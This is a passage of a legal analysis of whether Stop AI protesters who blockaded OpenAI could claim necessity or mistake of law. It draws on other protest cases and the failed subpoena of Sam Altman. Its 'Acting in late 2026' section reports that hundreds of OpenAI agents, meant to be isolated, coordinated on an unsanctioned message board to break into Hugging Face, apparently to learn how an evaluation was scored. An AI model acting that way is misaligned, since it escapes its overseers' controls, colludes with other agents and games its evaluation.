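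California courts do not have to follow *Schoon*, because it interprets federal law. Judge Fernandez, who was on the *Schoon* panel, agreed with the result but would not join the blanket rule, though he thought that protesters would probably lose in every similar case. The federal test also requires defendants to reasonably expect a direct causal link between their conduct and the harm they want to avert. California's instruction contains no separate requirement that the act be likely to work, so a defendant there could argue that she need only have acted "to prevent" the harm. But she must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary to prevent it, which is hard to argue if the act would change nothing.

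### What a blockade changes

If AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range, the expected loss is about 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. A trespass charge looks very minor by comparison.

But the 800 million figure measures the danger, while the benefit of the blockade is how much it reduces the risk. If protesters hold the doors for three hours and the risk stays at 10%, the expected number of lives saved is zero.

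A defender of the blockade could assume, more generously, that the publicity has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a ban that removes the whole risk. The blockade would then save 800 lives on average, one millionth of 800 million, and plenty of people would break a trespass law to do that.

The calculation has two problems. First, nobody knows whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, or whether the blockade makes a ban less likely by annoying people who might have supported one. Second, if a tiny chance of preventing a gigantic disaster were enough, anyone with a sufficiently frightening prediction could legally commit almost any minor crime. The Ninth Circuit described necessity as a utilitarian defense that permits crimes when they do more good than harm, but it required the benefit to be likely and did not multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes.

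A low probability of disaster does not by itself defeat a necessity defense. If a gas leak has a 10% chance of destroying a house tonight and a neighbor breaks a window to close the valve, she has a good claim of necessity because she removed the risk, even though the house would probably have survived. She would not have a good claim if she had instead chained the doors of the gas company's head office on a Saturday, because the leak would have continued.

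The size of the harm helps a defendant only if her act could plausibly have prevented it. This also affects the condition that she must not create a greater danger than she avoids. The fire risk from chained doors is trivial compared with extinction, but if chaining them does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, even that small danger is greater than the one she avoids.

### Sincere and reasonable belief

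Stop AI's defendants have little trouble proving that they sincerely fear AI, given what they gave up and risked for the campaign. But under the instruction, the defendant must also have believed that this particular act was necessary to prevent the harm.

A prosecutor could contest that belief by citing the organizer's 2024 post, which treated the blockades mainly as a way to trouble OpenAI and get attention. The defense could reply by citing Stop AI's proposal, which claims that repeated barricades could stop AGI. That claim is implausible, but a defendant could still sincerely believe it, and only the defendant's own belief counts on this point.

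Whether the belief was reasonable is a separate question. A jury might well accept that a reasonable person could fear extinction from AI in February 2025, because by then Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the risk. The defendants would not have to show that extinction was likely, only that a reasonable person would have seen a threat serious enough to require the act.

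The other part is whether a reasonable person would have thought a blockade necessary. Expert witnesses on AI risk cannot help much with that, and some might hurt the defendants' case. Most of the experts and organizations that share Stop AI's fears have chosen research, lobbying and lawful protest. The defense could argue that they are too timid or overestimate how much time is left, but their choice still gives a jury good reason to doubt that breaking the law was necessary.

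### A mistake about the law

The court rejected Hsiung's necessity defense but overturned his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, the charge under section 602(k) that Kaufmyn also faced. The judges ruled that a person who honestly but wrongly believes that necessity makes a protest legal may lack the specific intent these crimes require. They upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that refusing to leave is a general-intent crime, for which a mistake about the law is no excuse.

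The judges rejected the prosecution's argument that nobody can believe both that an act is legal and that they have no choice but to break the law. An activist can know that trespassing is normally a crime and sincerely think that an emergency makes it lawful this time.

A defense lawyer could use Reichstadter's remark to the crowd about a "right of necessity" to show what the protesters believed about the law before the police arrived. The remark is weaker evidence than Hsiung had, because he brought a law professor's detailed written opinion to the egg farm and consulted a former federal prosecutor before a later protest at a duck farm. Simpson, who writes for farm owners, warns that even a lawyer's opinion may not prove good faith if the lawyer set out to reach the desired answer.

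For Stop AI's defendants, the argument would apply to trespass with intent to interfere and perhaps to unlawful assembly, since that charge requires the defendant to have known that the gathering was unlawful. It would not excuse a refusal to disperse, which requires only that a person stay on purpose.

Within weeks of the ruling, California's attorney general and Hsiung's lawyers both asked the state supreme court to review the case, for opposite reasons, Roemer reported in July 2026. A lawyer in the attorney general's office objected that "a belief in necessity is now a defense." That overstates the holding, which covers only specific-intent crimes and beliefs held in good faith. Still, it is odd that protesters who fail to prove necessity may escape part of the punishment because they believed they could prove it.

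### Acting in late 2026

Under the instruction, jurors judge a defendant's belief as of the moment she acted. Someone who chained OpenAI's doors in February 2025 cannot justify that belief with later events, even those before her trial. A defendant who did the same thing in late 2026 could cite much more.

The most important new evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

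In 2025, a defendant had to rely largely on forecasts that advanced AI would escape human control. By late 2026, she could cite a case in which hundreds of agents had coordinated to do something their developer had not approved. That incident makes the fear more reasonable but does not establish an emergency, because the attack was over and was not an attempt to kill anyone. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The defense would still have to connect the incident to an imminent threat to life, and that threat to the OpenAI offices being blockaded.

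California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A defendant could tell a jury that her state government now considers OpenAI's conduct dangerous. This would also help her answer the argument that the law treats the company's work as harmless.

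The same lawsuit gives prosecutors a strong reply, because it shows that there is a legal way to restrain OpenAI. Hsiung could say that he had reported the farms to the authorities and that they did nothing, but a protester who blocked OpenAI's doors after November 16 would be doing so while the authorities were already taking action. She could fairly object that a lawsuit over one break-in may take years and may never address extinction, but the judges in *Weller* did not require a legal alternative to be fast or certain to succeed.

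The law had also become clearer by then, to her disadvantage. In February 2025, a protester might honestly have thought that the necessity defense covered a planned blockade. After April 2026, anyone who looked up *Hsiung* to learn about the mistake-of-law defense would read in the same opinion that a planned protest is not an emergency. She would therefore have a weaker claim than Kaufmyn to have thought that the blockade was legal, even though she would have better reasons to fear AI.

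## How courts treated necessity claims by other protesters

Protesters had claimed necessity many times before Stop AI did, usually without success. Six cases from California and three other states ended in outcomes ranging from jail to outright acquittal.

| Defendants | Act | Did the judge allow necessity? | Result | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne Hsiung, California, tried in 2023 | Led a protest inside an egg farm and supported another at a duck farm | No | Convicted on three of four counts; an appeals court reversed two in 2026 | 90 days in jail |
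| Zoe Rosenberg, California, 2025 | Took four chickens from a slaughterhouse | No | Convicted of a felony and three misdemeanors | 90 days in jail, up to 60 of them in alternatives such as home confinement |
| Seven protesters, California, 2026 | Blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours | She let defendants testify about it | Convicted of several misdemeanors; jury deadlocked on two charges | 30 days in jail, up to 15 of them in a work program |
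| Three drivers, Minnesota, 2025 | Shielded marchers with their cars | Yes | Acquitted | None |
| George Taylor, Washington, 2021 ruling | Stood on railroad tracks | Yes, after appeals | State supreme court let a jury hear the defense | None at that stage |
| Thirteen protesters, Massachusetts, 2018 | Blocked construction of a gas pipeline | Yes | Found not responsible | None |

### Mistake of law at the poultry farms

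*Hsiung* ruled out the necessity defense for most planned protests in California, but it also gave protesters a second defense, mistake of law. The appeals judges thought that defense mattered because of what had happened at trial.

Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer, represented himself before a Sonoma County jury on two felony counts of conspiracy to trespass and two misdemeanor counts of trespass. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity, ruling that the defense covers harm to people, not animals. She did let him argue one narrow mistake of law. A California statute allows people to enter property to feed an impounded animal that has gone more than 12 hours without food or water, and jurors could consider whether he had honestly believed it applied to him.

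That left Hsiung defending a belief he had barely relied on. He had gone to the egg farm to remove sick hens, carrying a law professor's opinion that was mostly about necessity. The judge ordered every reference to necessity cut from the opinion. One of the farm's owners then testified for the prosecution that he never saw activists give the birds food or water. During deliberations, jurors asked whether "the law" in the judge's instruction meant the law in general, and she told them they could consider the feeding statute. The jury convicted Hsiung on three counts and could not agree on the fourth. Roemer reported that he served about half of his 90-day sentence.

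The California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had denied Hsiung a complete defense. It relied on *People v. Urziceanu*, a 2005 case about a man who believed that California's medical marijuana law allowed his sales. His belief did not excuse the sales, but it could be a defense to conspiracy, because conspirators must intend to break the law. The court applied this reasoning to Hsiung's conspiracy conviction and then to his conviction under section 602(k) for trespass with intent to interfere with a business.

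The second step is weaker because the judges treated both crimes as requiring an intent to violate the law, without explaining separately why that is true of the trespass. A protester who chains a door to keep staff out intends to obstruct a business, whatever she believes about the law.

Trial judges must follow the ruling because published appeals court opinions bind them throughout California. The attorney general had asked the Supreme Court of California to depublish the opinion, which would have removed its force as precedent. The court's *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026) record that the justices denied both review and depublication. The denials leave the necessity defense available to anyone charged under section 602(k), as Wynd Kaufmyn was, but do not mean that the justices agreed with the opinion.

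Mistake of law is easier for a defendant to establish than necessity. She would have to prove necessity herself, but a mistake of law concerns an element of the crime, so she only has to raise a reasonable doubt about whether she had the required intent. She also does not have to show that there was an emergency, only that she honestly believed the law excused her.

The defense could also introduce some evidence about extinction after a judge has ruled out necessity. The appeals court said Hsiung should have been allowed to use some or all of his experts' opinions to show what he believed. By the same logic, a Stop AI defendant could ask to show the jury the warnings and legal advice she read before the blockade. The jury would consider them as evidence of her state of mind, not as proof that AI is dangerous, and the judge could still exclude some of them on other grounds.

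A judge can refuse the instruction if the defendant knew facts that made her belief "wholly unreasonable." The organizer's October 2024 post could help either side. He predicted arrests, which a prosecutor could cite as proof that the group knew it was breaking the law. But he also expected a jury to accept a necessity defense, which suggests he believed the law allowed the group's actions.

Jurors can hear a necessity defense and reject it, but in Zoe Rosenberg's case the judge ruled it out before trial. Rosenberg, a 23-year-old member of Direct Action Everywhere, the animal rights group Hsiung co-founded, used a fake badge and an earpiece to pass as a worker at a Petaluma Poultry plant and took four chickens, according to Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025). She said she was rescuing them from cruelty. In *I'm Going Into Trial With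 No Legal Defenses. I Still Have Hope* (2025), she wrote that Judge Kenneth Gnoss excluded the defense because the law treats an animal as "something," not "someone."

Judge Gnoss told the jury that a good-faith mistake about the law was a defense to conspiracy and to trespass with intent to interfere with a business, according to Direct Action Everywhere (2025). He declined to add that jurors should judge the defendant's good faith by what she herself believed. The jury convicted her of felony conspiracy and three misdemeanors after a seven-week trial.

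The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025) gives the prosecution's view of why Rosenberg lost. Her associates had entered the plant at night through a cut fence, hidden cameras there and put tracking devices on all twelve of its transport trailers. Her group had listed an unspecified action for that date months in advance. At trial the defense produced photographs of only two of the four birds, and prosecutors said neither showed the wounds she had described. That last criticism is a little unfair, since a ruling against necessity removes much of the reason to present such evidence.

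Prosecutors asked for six months in jail, and the maximum was four and a half years. Gnoss sentenced Rosenberg to 90 days, allowed alternatives to jail for 60 of them, and added two years of probation. He also set restitution at about $102,000, an amount she planned to contest.

Secrecy probably hurt Rosenberg's claim of good faith. People who think they are acting legally may still use a disguise to avoid being stopped, but a jury can easily read it as a sign of guilt. Stop AI's members would have a stronger claim of good faith because they announced their sit-ins and explained themselves through a bullhorn. That openness would help them argue mistake of law, but it also proves planning, which weakens a necessity defense.

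A jury may also acquit after a judge has barred the necessity defense. Alexandra Paul and Alicia Santurio, two other Direct Action Everywhere activists, took two chickens from a truck outside a slaughterhouse. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Axes 'Necessity Defense' in Chicken Rescue Case* reports that the judge barred the defense on the ground that it protects only people. In March 2023, a Merced County jury found them not guilty of theft.

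### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

The bridge case is the closest to Stop AI's in place and time. The same district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, prosecuted it in San Francisco, and the protesters had also physically blocked other people's way.

On April 15, 2024, protesters driving south from Marin County stopped a line of cars on the Golden Gate Bridge and put their arms through pipes to form a barrier across the lanes, according to David (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*. They held up traffic into San Francisco for four hours to demand that US lawmakers end military support for Israel. Jenkins charged 26 people. Nineteen of those cases were later dropped, dismissed or diverted, and the other seven defendants stood trial in May 2026.

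The seven faced a felony charge of conspiracy and several misdemeanors, including false imprisonment of the people stuck in their cars. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Rachel Lederman, a lawyer at a nonprofit that defends protesters, said these were San Francisco's first conspiracy charges over a nonviolent protest in at least 35 years. Six defendants could have received 14 years in prison and the seventh 15, according to KQED's *Activists Defend Golden Gate Bridge Shutdown in Gaza War Protest Trial*.

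Judge Teresa Caffese rejected prosecutors' request to ban the word "genocide" and let defendants tell the jury why they had thought the blockade necessary. Conrad De Jesus testified that he had spoken for a ceasefire resolution at Oakland City Council meetings, written to his congressional representative and marched in rallies, and had turned to direct action when none of it seemed to get politicians' attention. Sara Cantor said that Israel's expected attack on Rafah had made her look for a faster way to be heard, Local News Matters reported. In their opening statements, defense lawyers described one protester who had traveled to Palestine and another who had heard a trauma surgeon's account of treating patients in Gaza, according to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Protest Trial Opens in San Francisco*.

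These defendants had a much stronger claim to an emergency than Stop AI does, because people were already dying in large numbers and the attack on Rafah was a specific event that seemed close. They also said they had planned very little. According to Cantor and De Jesus, the protesters largely settled the details at a meeting the day before. De Jesus missed that meeting and testified that he did not know the plan until he was in a car on the way to the bridge. The prosecutor was openly skeptical, since De Jesus had ended up chained to other people inside a locking device. De Jesus said he had volunteered because he had done the same thing at a Lockheed Martin site.

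The protesters had difficulty connecting the bridge blockade to preventing harm in Gaza. Stopping commuters in California could save someone in Rafah only if it led American politicians to hold back weapons. Cantor said she felt the protest had achieved its immediate goal when the Biden administration briefly paused deliveries. But the administration was under pressure from many directions, and she offered no evidence that the blockade had contributed to the pause.

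The blockade also clearly harmed bystanders. Hundreds of people were stuck for about four hours, and prosecutors said they had no bathrooms, food or water. The district attorney's office put the lost tolls at about $156,000 and said the stoppage had made medical emergencies more dangerous. Cantor answered that she had expected the authorities to open another lane and that the protesters were ready to leave if someone needed urgent help. The highway patrol captain in charge that day testified that he never considered opening the lane.

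After about three weeks of deliberation, the jury convicted all seven of false imprisonment, obstructing a thoroughfare and unlawful assembly. It also convicted Cantor of refusing to disperse. Jurors split 10 to 2 for guilty on conspiracy and 11 to 1 for not guilty on trespass, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026). Caffese declared a mistrial on those two charges.

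It is unclear whether Caffese also gave the jury a formal instruction on necessity. If she did, the jurors must have rejected the defense, because it would have excused the false imprisonment along with everything else. The vote on trespass therefore probably had little to do with necessity. Some jurors may have doubted that driving onto a public bridge is trespassing. The two holdouts on conspiracy could have believed that the protesters honestly thought they were acting legally, since *Hsiung* had come out three weeks before the trial began, but the published vote counts don't confirm this.

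At the sentencing in August, prosecutors dropped the two unresolved charges. Caffese sentenced each defendant to 30 days in county jail, 15 of which they could spend in a work program, plus six months of probation and more than $1,000 in fines, according to Mission Local (2026). She allowed Cantor, who has a disability, to serve the second half under house arrest. The convictions carried sentences of up to about five years. With credit for four days already served, each defendant would probably spend no more than 15 days in jail, according to Richmondside. Their spokesperson said they all planned to appeal.

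Before announcing the sentences, Caffese read out a juror's letter asking for leniency and praised the defendants' kindness and dedication. Then she invoked Martin Luther King Jr. and told the defendants they had known they were breaking the law and should be prepared to accept the consequences. The judges in *Weller* had said much the same to the anti-nuclear protesters in 1985. Neither court treated sincerity as a legal excuse, but Caffese evidently gave it some weight in choosing sentences far below the maximum.

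Insisting on a trial was risky for the seven bridge protesters. Dozens of people who had blocked the Bay Bridge in November 2023 made a deal with Jenkins's office that kept them out of jail. The comparison is imperfect because those people faced only misdemeanors, while the seven faced heavier charges from the start. Still, a group that wants a jury to hear its cause, as Stop AI did, has to turn down such a deal. Kaufmyn also went to jail after a trial, although her blockade had not stranded anyone on a bridge.

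### Protesters who won

The clearest recent success for a necessity claim came in a Minneapolis traffic ticket case. On October 1, 2024, Jessica Sundin, Emily Newberg and Sarah Martin acted as car marshals, drivers who use their vehicles to shield marchers from traffic, for a march at the University of Minnesota. A witness with seven years of experience running marches testified that local organizers developed the practice in 2020, after cars had driven through protests about a dozen times.

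Police cited the three drivers for impeding traffic by driving too slowly, and the prosecutor later added a charge of running a red light. Both were petty misdemeanors, which in Minnesota bring a fine but no jail time. Judge Bev Benson of Hennepin County District Court heard the case over Zoom without a jury and explained her verdict in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, dated May 8, 2025.

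The slow-driving charge failed because the statute allows slow driving where safety requires it, and the drivers had a crowd on foot in front of them. Benson used necessity only for the red light. Minnesota's test requires that there be no legal alternative, that the harm be imminent, that breaking the law directly prevent it, and that the harm avoided significantly exceed the harm done.

Traffic camera video made those conditions easy to check. At least six people stood in the intersection while oncoming traffic had a green light. The drivers pulled in front of them, stayed for about a minute while the rest of the march passed, and caused no injury or damage. If the drivers had waited for a green light, the people in the intersection would have been left exposed. Soon after, a car following the march nearly hit someone.

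The prosecutor cited an earlier Minnesota decision to argue that protesters who had legal alternatives cannot claim necessity, and that these drivers therefore could not. Benson acknowledged that the six could have waited for the light to change, but she found no evidence that the drivers could have made them wait. She wrote that the nature of the protest was "irrelevant." She was judging whether three people could run a red light to protect pedestrians, and she would presumably have reached the same result if the pedestrians had not been protesting.

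A California judge might well have ruled the other way. California denies the necessity defense to a defendant who substantially contributed to the emergency, a condition missing from the test Benson applied. The six people in the intersection wore high-visibility vests and were apparently marshals for the same march, so the organizers had helped create the danger from which the drivers protected them. The drivers had also come prepared to block traffic, which could also count against them after *Hsiung*.

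Climate protesters have persuaded some judges to accept a much less direct link between the act and the harm. In 2016 George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor in Spokane, Washington, stood on railroad tracks to protest trains carrying coal and oil. Prosecutors charged him with trespassing and obstructing a train. A local judge let him argue necessity, and prosecutors appealed.

In *State v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court sided with Taylor. The dispute had narrowed to whether he had any reasonable legal alternative. He offered evidence that he had tried lawful methods without success, and the court held that a jury could decide whether that was enough. Stop AI would need a similar ruling, but California's courts will not give it one soon. Hsiung cited the decision in his appeal, and the California Court of Appeal wrote in a footnote that it disagreed with the Washington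 ruling to the extent that the ruling conflicted with California law.

Thirteen people were due to stand trial in March 2018 for helping to block construction of a gas pipeline in Boston's West Roxbury neighborhood. Prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, the legal equivalent of a parking ticket, which canceled the jury trial. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let the defendants explain briefly why they had acted, then found them not responsible by reason of necessity.

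That result is encouraging for Stop AI, because blocking a local pipeline is at least as remote from preventing the worst effects of climate change as blocking an office door is from preventing human extinction. But it carries little legal weight, because a trial judge's finding on a civil infraction does not bind any other court, and no prosecutor had to answer a full necessity case with experts and cross-examination.

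### Why some protesters won and others lost

Courts treated these cases differently largely because some of the acts prevented harm more directly than others. The Minneapolis drivers used their own cars to protect the marchers, which worked whether or not anyone changed their mind. The bridge protesters needed politicians to respond. The Boston protesters fall in between, since blocking a trench does delay a pipeline, even if the delay has no measurable effect on the climate. Stop AI's blockade was more like the bridge protest than the trench protest, because OpenAI could go on training its models while its doors were shut.

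The size of the penalty also seems to have mattered. Both outright wins on necessity came from judges sitting without juries, on charges that could not lead to jail. Excusing a four-hour closure of a major bridge invites others to try it, a risk that is small for a one-minute traffic violation. Stop AI's defendants faced misdemeanors that could each bring months in jail, so a judge had more reason to be cautious.

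The state where protesters were prosecuted also mattered. In Washington, a jury may decide whether years of lawful protest were futile, but in California, under *Weller*, a judge can decide that question against the defendant before any juror hears it. If Taylor had been prosecuted in San Francisco and Stop AI in Spokane, Taylor might have lost before trial and Stop AI might have reached a jury.

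Harm to bystanders weakened the bridge protesters' necessity claim. Stop AI compares well here because the office whose doors it chained was closed. But a necessity claim can fail on other grounds even when a protest does little harm. Hsiung's activists wore protective gear to avoid spreading disease, and he still lost on necessity because he had planned the protest.

An AI case could resemble the one in Minneapolis. Suppose that in July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face, a protester had forced open a locked server room and cut the power to the machines running them. The harm would have been specific and already under way, and cutting the power would have stopped it. The protester would still have to show that nobody with authorized access could have done so in time. She would also have to convince a California judge that a computer break-in is a "significant evil."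 The judges in *Hsiung* noted that some other states accept damage to property as a basis for necessity, but they did not decide the question for California.

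## The plan for a public trial and the subpoena of Sam Altman

Stop AI's members wanted prosecutors to take them to trial. They told KQED they were going to court to raise awareness of their cause rather than to prove their innocence. A guilty plea or a dismissal would have ended the case without testimony.

The defendants could admit the blockades without pleading guilty because they claimed necessity. Denying that they had blocked the doors would have undercut that defense, which was that they had to block them.

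### What the group expected from a trial

The plan began with the first prosecutions. In its notice of a trial set for January 2025, Stop AI said that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would plead necessity because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone." The group's organizer expected Kirchner and others to testify about both extinction and the harms AI was already causing. When a reader warned that OpenAI might also sue the protesters for damages, the organizer replied that he was not sure whether to see this as a serious personal risk or a great opportunity to argue against the company in public.

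Wynd Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail. She could have received up to a year and guessed that she would get about 30 days, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026). She said she was "just focused on getting the message out."

Stop AI told reporters that the trial would be the first in history in which "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat," which overstates what jurors do. They find a defendant guilty or not guilty of each charge and do not have to explain why. All twelve jurors could believe that AI may kill everyone and still convict Kaufmyn because they thought that chaining an office door would not help. They could also acquit her of interfering with a business for a reason unrelated to AI, such as doubt that a closed office was "open to the public."

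A trial could still help the group, because jurors might listen to experts for days and hear a prosecutor challenge them, while people answer a pollster in seconds. Kaufmyn thought her trial would take about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defense, and less if not. Reporters could pass on the testimony to a much larger audience, whatever the verdict.

But the group controlled very little of this. The judge could keep out the evidence about extinction, the prosecutor could drop the charges, and reporters could stay away.

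### The subpoena on stage

In fall 2025, the defense tried to bring Sam Altman to court with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce evidence. The subpoena came from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Its investigators first tried several times to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to a spokesperson quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

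On Monday, November 3, Altman was speaking with Steve Kerr, head coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team, at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco. Early in the event, an investigator climbed onto the stage, held out an envelope and said he had a subpoena for Altman. The moderator, Manny Yekutiel, kept him from reaching Altman, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. A security official took the papers while the audience jeered, according to The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*.

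Stop AI claimed responsibility on social media for the public delivery of the subpoena, which looked like a stunt. The public defender's office confirmed the next day that the man who delivered it worked for the agency, according to the news report reposted by OccupySF. The office said he had served Altman as "a potential witness in a pending criminal case." If the earlier attempts to serve Altman happened as the office described them, it had a practical reason to approach him in public. The subpoena also brought Stop AI publicity, and KQED wrote that it made national headlines.

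Altman never took the papers, but that probably made no legal difference. The Daily Beast noted that in California, service can be valid even if the recipient refuses to touch the document.

Quartz prematurely reported that Altman had to appear as a witness. A public defender in California can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge, so no court had yet decided whether Altman had anything relevant to say. The recipient can ask a judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena, and Altman's lawyers did.

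One of them, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment to KQED. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MTO Secures Dismissal of Trade Secret Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) lists him on the team that defended OpenAI against trade secret claims by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista declined to rule on the request and left it to whichever judge would preside over the trial. This was sensible because Altman's testimony would matter mainly if the jury was going to hear a necessity defense, and the trial judge would decide that too.

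A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF. This probably happened after December 5, when KQED still described the question as open. Gazetteer SF did not name the judge or report the judge's reasons.

### When a company head must testify

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to compel witnesses to appear, including the heads of large companies. Defendants have to show that the testimony would help them on an issue in the case.

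In an ordinary trespass case, the head of a company rarely has useful testimony. The jury needs to learn where each defendant sat, who asked them to leave and whether they refused. Police officers and security guards can answer those questions, and Altman probably could not unless he was there. He would have been an obvious witness if he had personally given the protesters permission to stay, but nobody claimed that.

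The subpoena was therefore most likely quashed because Altman's testimony was not relevant. Without a necessity defense, his views on extinction had no bearing on whether Kaufmyn trespassed. This explanation fits her comments in June 2026, when she said that her legal team hoped to reissue the subpoena and that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defense.

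Altman's lawyers may also have argued that the subpoena was a burden and that other witnesses could cover the same ground. Executives often make that argument in civil cases. Daily Journal's *Lawyers oppose Anthropic leader's subpoena in OPENAI case* (2025) reports that an Anthropic co-founder did so when he was subpoenaed by writers suing OpenAI over copyright. He claimed no unique knowledge of OpenAI's practices, although he had worked there for 18 months. Altman could not plausibly claim that about OpenAI, but he could about a Saturday protest outside its doors. A criminal defendant has a stronger right to witnesses than someone suing over copyright, so this argument alone would have been weaker against Kaufmyn.

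Stop AI also gave Altman's lawyers a way to argue that the defendants wanted him for publicity. In its invitation to a November 21 press conference outside the courthouse, the group promised a "first-of-a-kind trial in history" and quoted Reichstadter calling on the public to take direct action and halt superintelligence projects everywhere. A desire for publicity would not make Altman irrelevant as a witness, but it would give a judge a reason to look harder at why the defense needed him.

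### What Altman could have proved

Reichstadter said the blockades had led to Altman being called to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity." No competent witness for OpenAI would have said that, though Altman might have repeated his public warnings. On the night of the subpoena, he told the theater audience that AI was unusual because "it could go really wrong," and people laughed, according to Gazetteer SF's *A table divided*.

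The defense did not need Altman's testimony to show that he had said such things. Kaufmyn could testify that she had read his "lights out for all of us" remark and that it frightened her, which would help show that her fear was sincere and reasonable.

Altman's live testimony would have been more useful than an old interview for showing that the danger was real. The hearsay rule generally keeps lawyers from using a statement made outside court to prove that it is true, so a judge might have let jurors hear the interview only as evidence of what Kaufmyn believed. If Altman had testified that OpenAI's work could kill everyone, jurors could have treated that as evidence of the danger itself.

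He could also have described what OpenAI knew in February 2025 about its unreleased models, how soon it expected to build AGI, and what its safety tests had found. Such testimony would have helped the defense show an emergency, but it would have been less helpful in showing that Kaufmyn's belief was reasonable, because she could not have relied on information she did not have.

None of this would have shown that a blockade was necessary. The prosecutor could have asked Altman whether the protesters had delayed any of OpenAI's research, and he would probably have said no. Altman could also have described the company's safety work and the benefits it expects from AI, and jurors who had only read about him might have found him persuasive. Calling him would have been a considerable legal risk for the defense, though few witnesses would have brought the case more publicity.

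A few months later, on May 12, 2026, Altman did testify before a jury in a different case, in federal court in Oakland. He was answering Musk's accusation that he "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a for-profit business (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Altman's knowledge was central to that dispute because Musk was suing him over decisions he had helped make. Kaufmyn's lawyers could point to no comparable connection between Altman and the chained doors.

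### Seventeen months of postponements

The first trial date was January 6, 2025. The jury that eventually heard a Stop AI case reached its verdict in June 2026.

| Trial date | Defendants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 6, 2025 | Kirchner and Reichstadter, over the three 2024 blockades | No trial; Stop AI had expected a delay until late January |
| November 21, 2025 | Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn | Postponed to December 5; Evangelista issued a warrant for Kirchner, who did not appear |
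| December 5, 2025 | The same three | Postponed to January 29, 2026 |
| January 29, 2026 | The same three | No trial of any Stop AI member until Kaufmyn's |
| Verdict announced June 9, 2026 | Kaufmyn alone, over the February 2025 blockade | Convicted |

California generally entitles people charged with misdemeanors to a trial within 45 days of their first formal court appearance, or 30 days if they are in jail. They can agree to wait longer, and a judge can postpone the trial for good cause. The Stop AI defendants may have agreed to some of the delays, though press reports do not say who asked for them. Kirchner's absence and the dispute over Altman's subpoena would both have given the lawyers reasons to want more time.

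The delays made it harder to keep reporters interested. On November 21, less than three weeks after the scene with Altman, reporters gathered on the courthouse steps to hear Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. A trial that week could have used that attention, but the hearing ended in another postponement, as Levy reported for KALW, with no testimony to write about.

Stop AI had little time to prepare when Kaufmyn's trial finally came. She told Gazetteer SF that the court hadn't ordered her to appear until the Thursday before. She blamed the short notice for the poor turnout at her press conference, though she thought many people were watching the livestream. Short notice can't fully explain the turnout, because Stop AI's event pages list only five attendees for the January 2025 trial date and 18 for the November press conference, both of which the group advertised in advance. Few people seem to have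 been interested in the court case even when they knew about it.

Musk's case reached a jury first. Nine jurors from the Bay Area heard testimony from Stuart Russell, who later testified for Kaufmyn. The judge in Musk's trial barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), but AI's dangers still came up in court, SecurityWeek reported. The ruling left Stop AI's claim to a historic first mostly intact. But reporters had already covered a trial with Musk, Altman and Russell, and a misdemeanor case against a retired teacher was a much smaller story.

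Delay was a particular problem for people who thought the world might end soon. The verdict came 200 days after the November 21 trial date. On Kaufmyn's timetable of one to three years, that was more than half of the time left if the worst happened in one year, and almost a fifth if it happened in three.

The wait did give Kaufmyn one legal advantage, because by June 2026 her lawyer could cite *Hsiung* to support a mistake-of-law defense, which had not been possible in December 2025.

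She got more press attention later, when she went to jail. In August, International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest and repeated her wish to "sound the alarm." That supports the group's belief that punishment attracts attention. It is less encouraging for the plan to reach the public through testimony, because the coverage focused on a 69-year-old woman going to jail rather than on what an expert had told the jury.

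### Reichstadter's arrest in December 2025

On Wednesday, December 3, two days before the trial was due to start, Reichstadter announced on X that he would continue to protest at OpenAI. He went back on Thursday despite the judge's order to stay away, and police arrested him outside the headquarters.

He was in San Francisco County Jail that evening, accused of violating the judge's order. He was still being held there without bond on Friday, when his trial should have begun. KQED described him as protesting and did not report that he had blocked a door.

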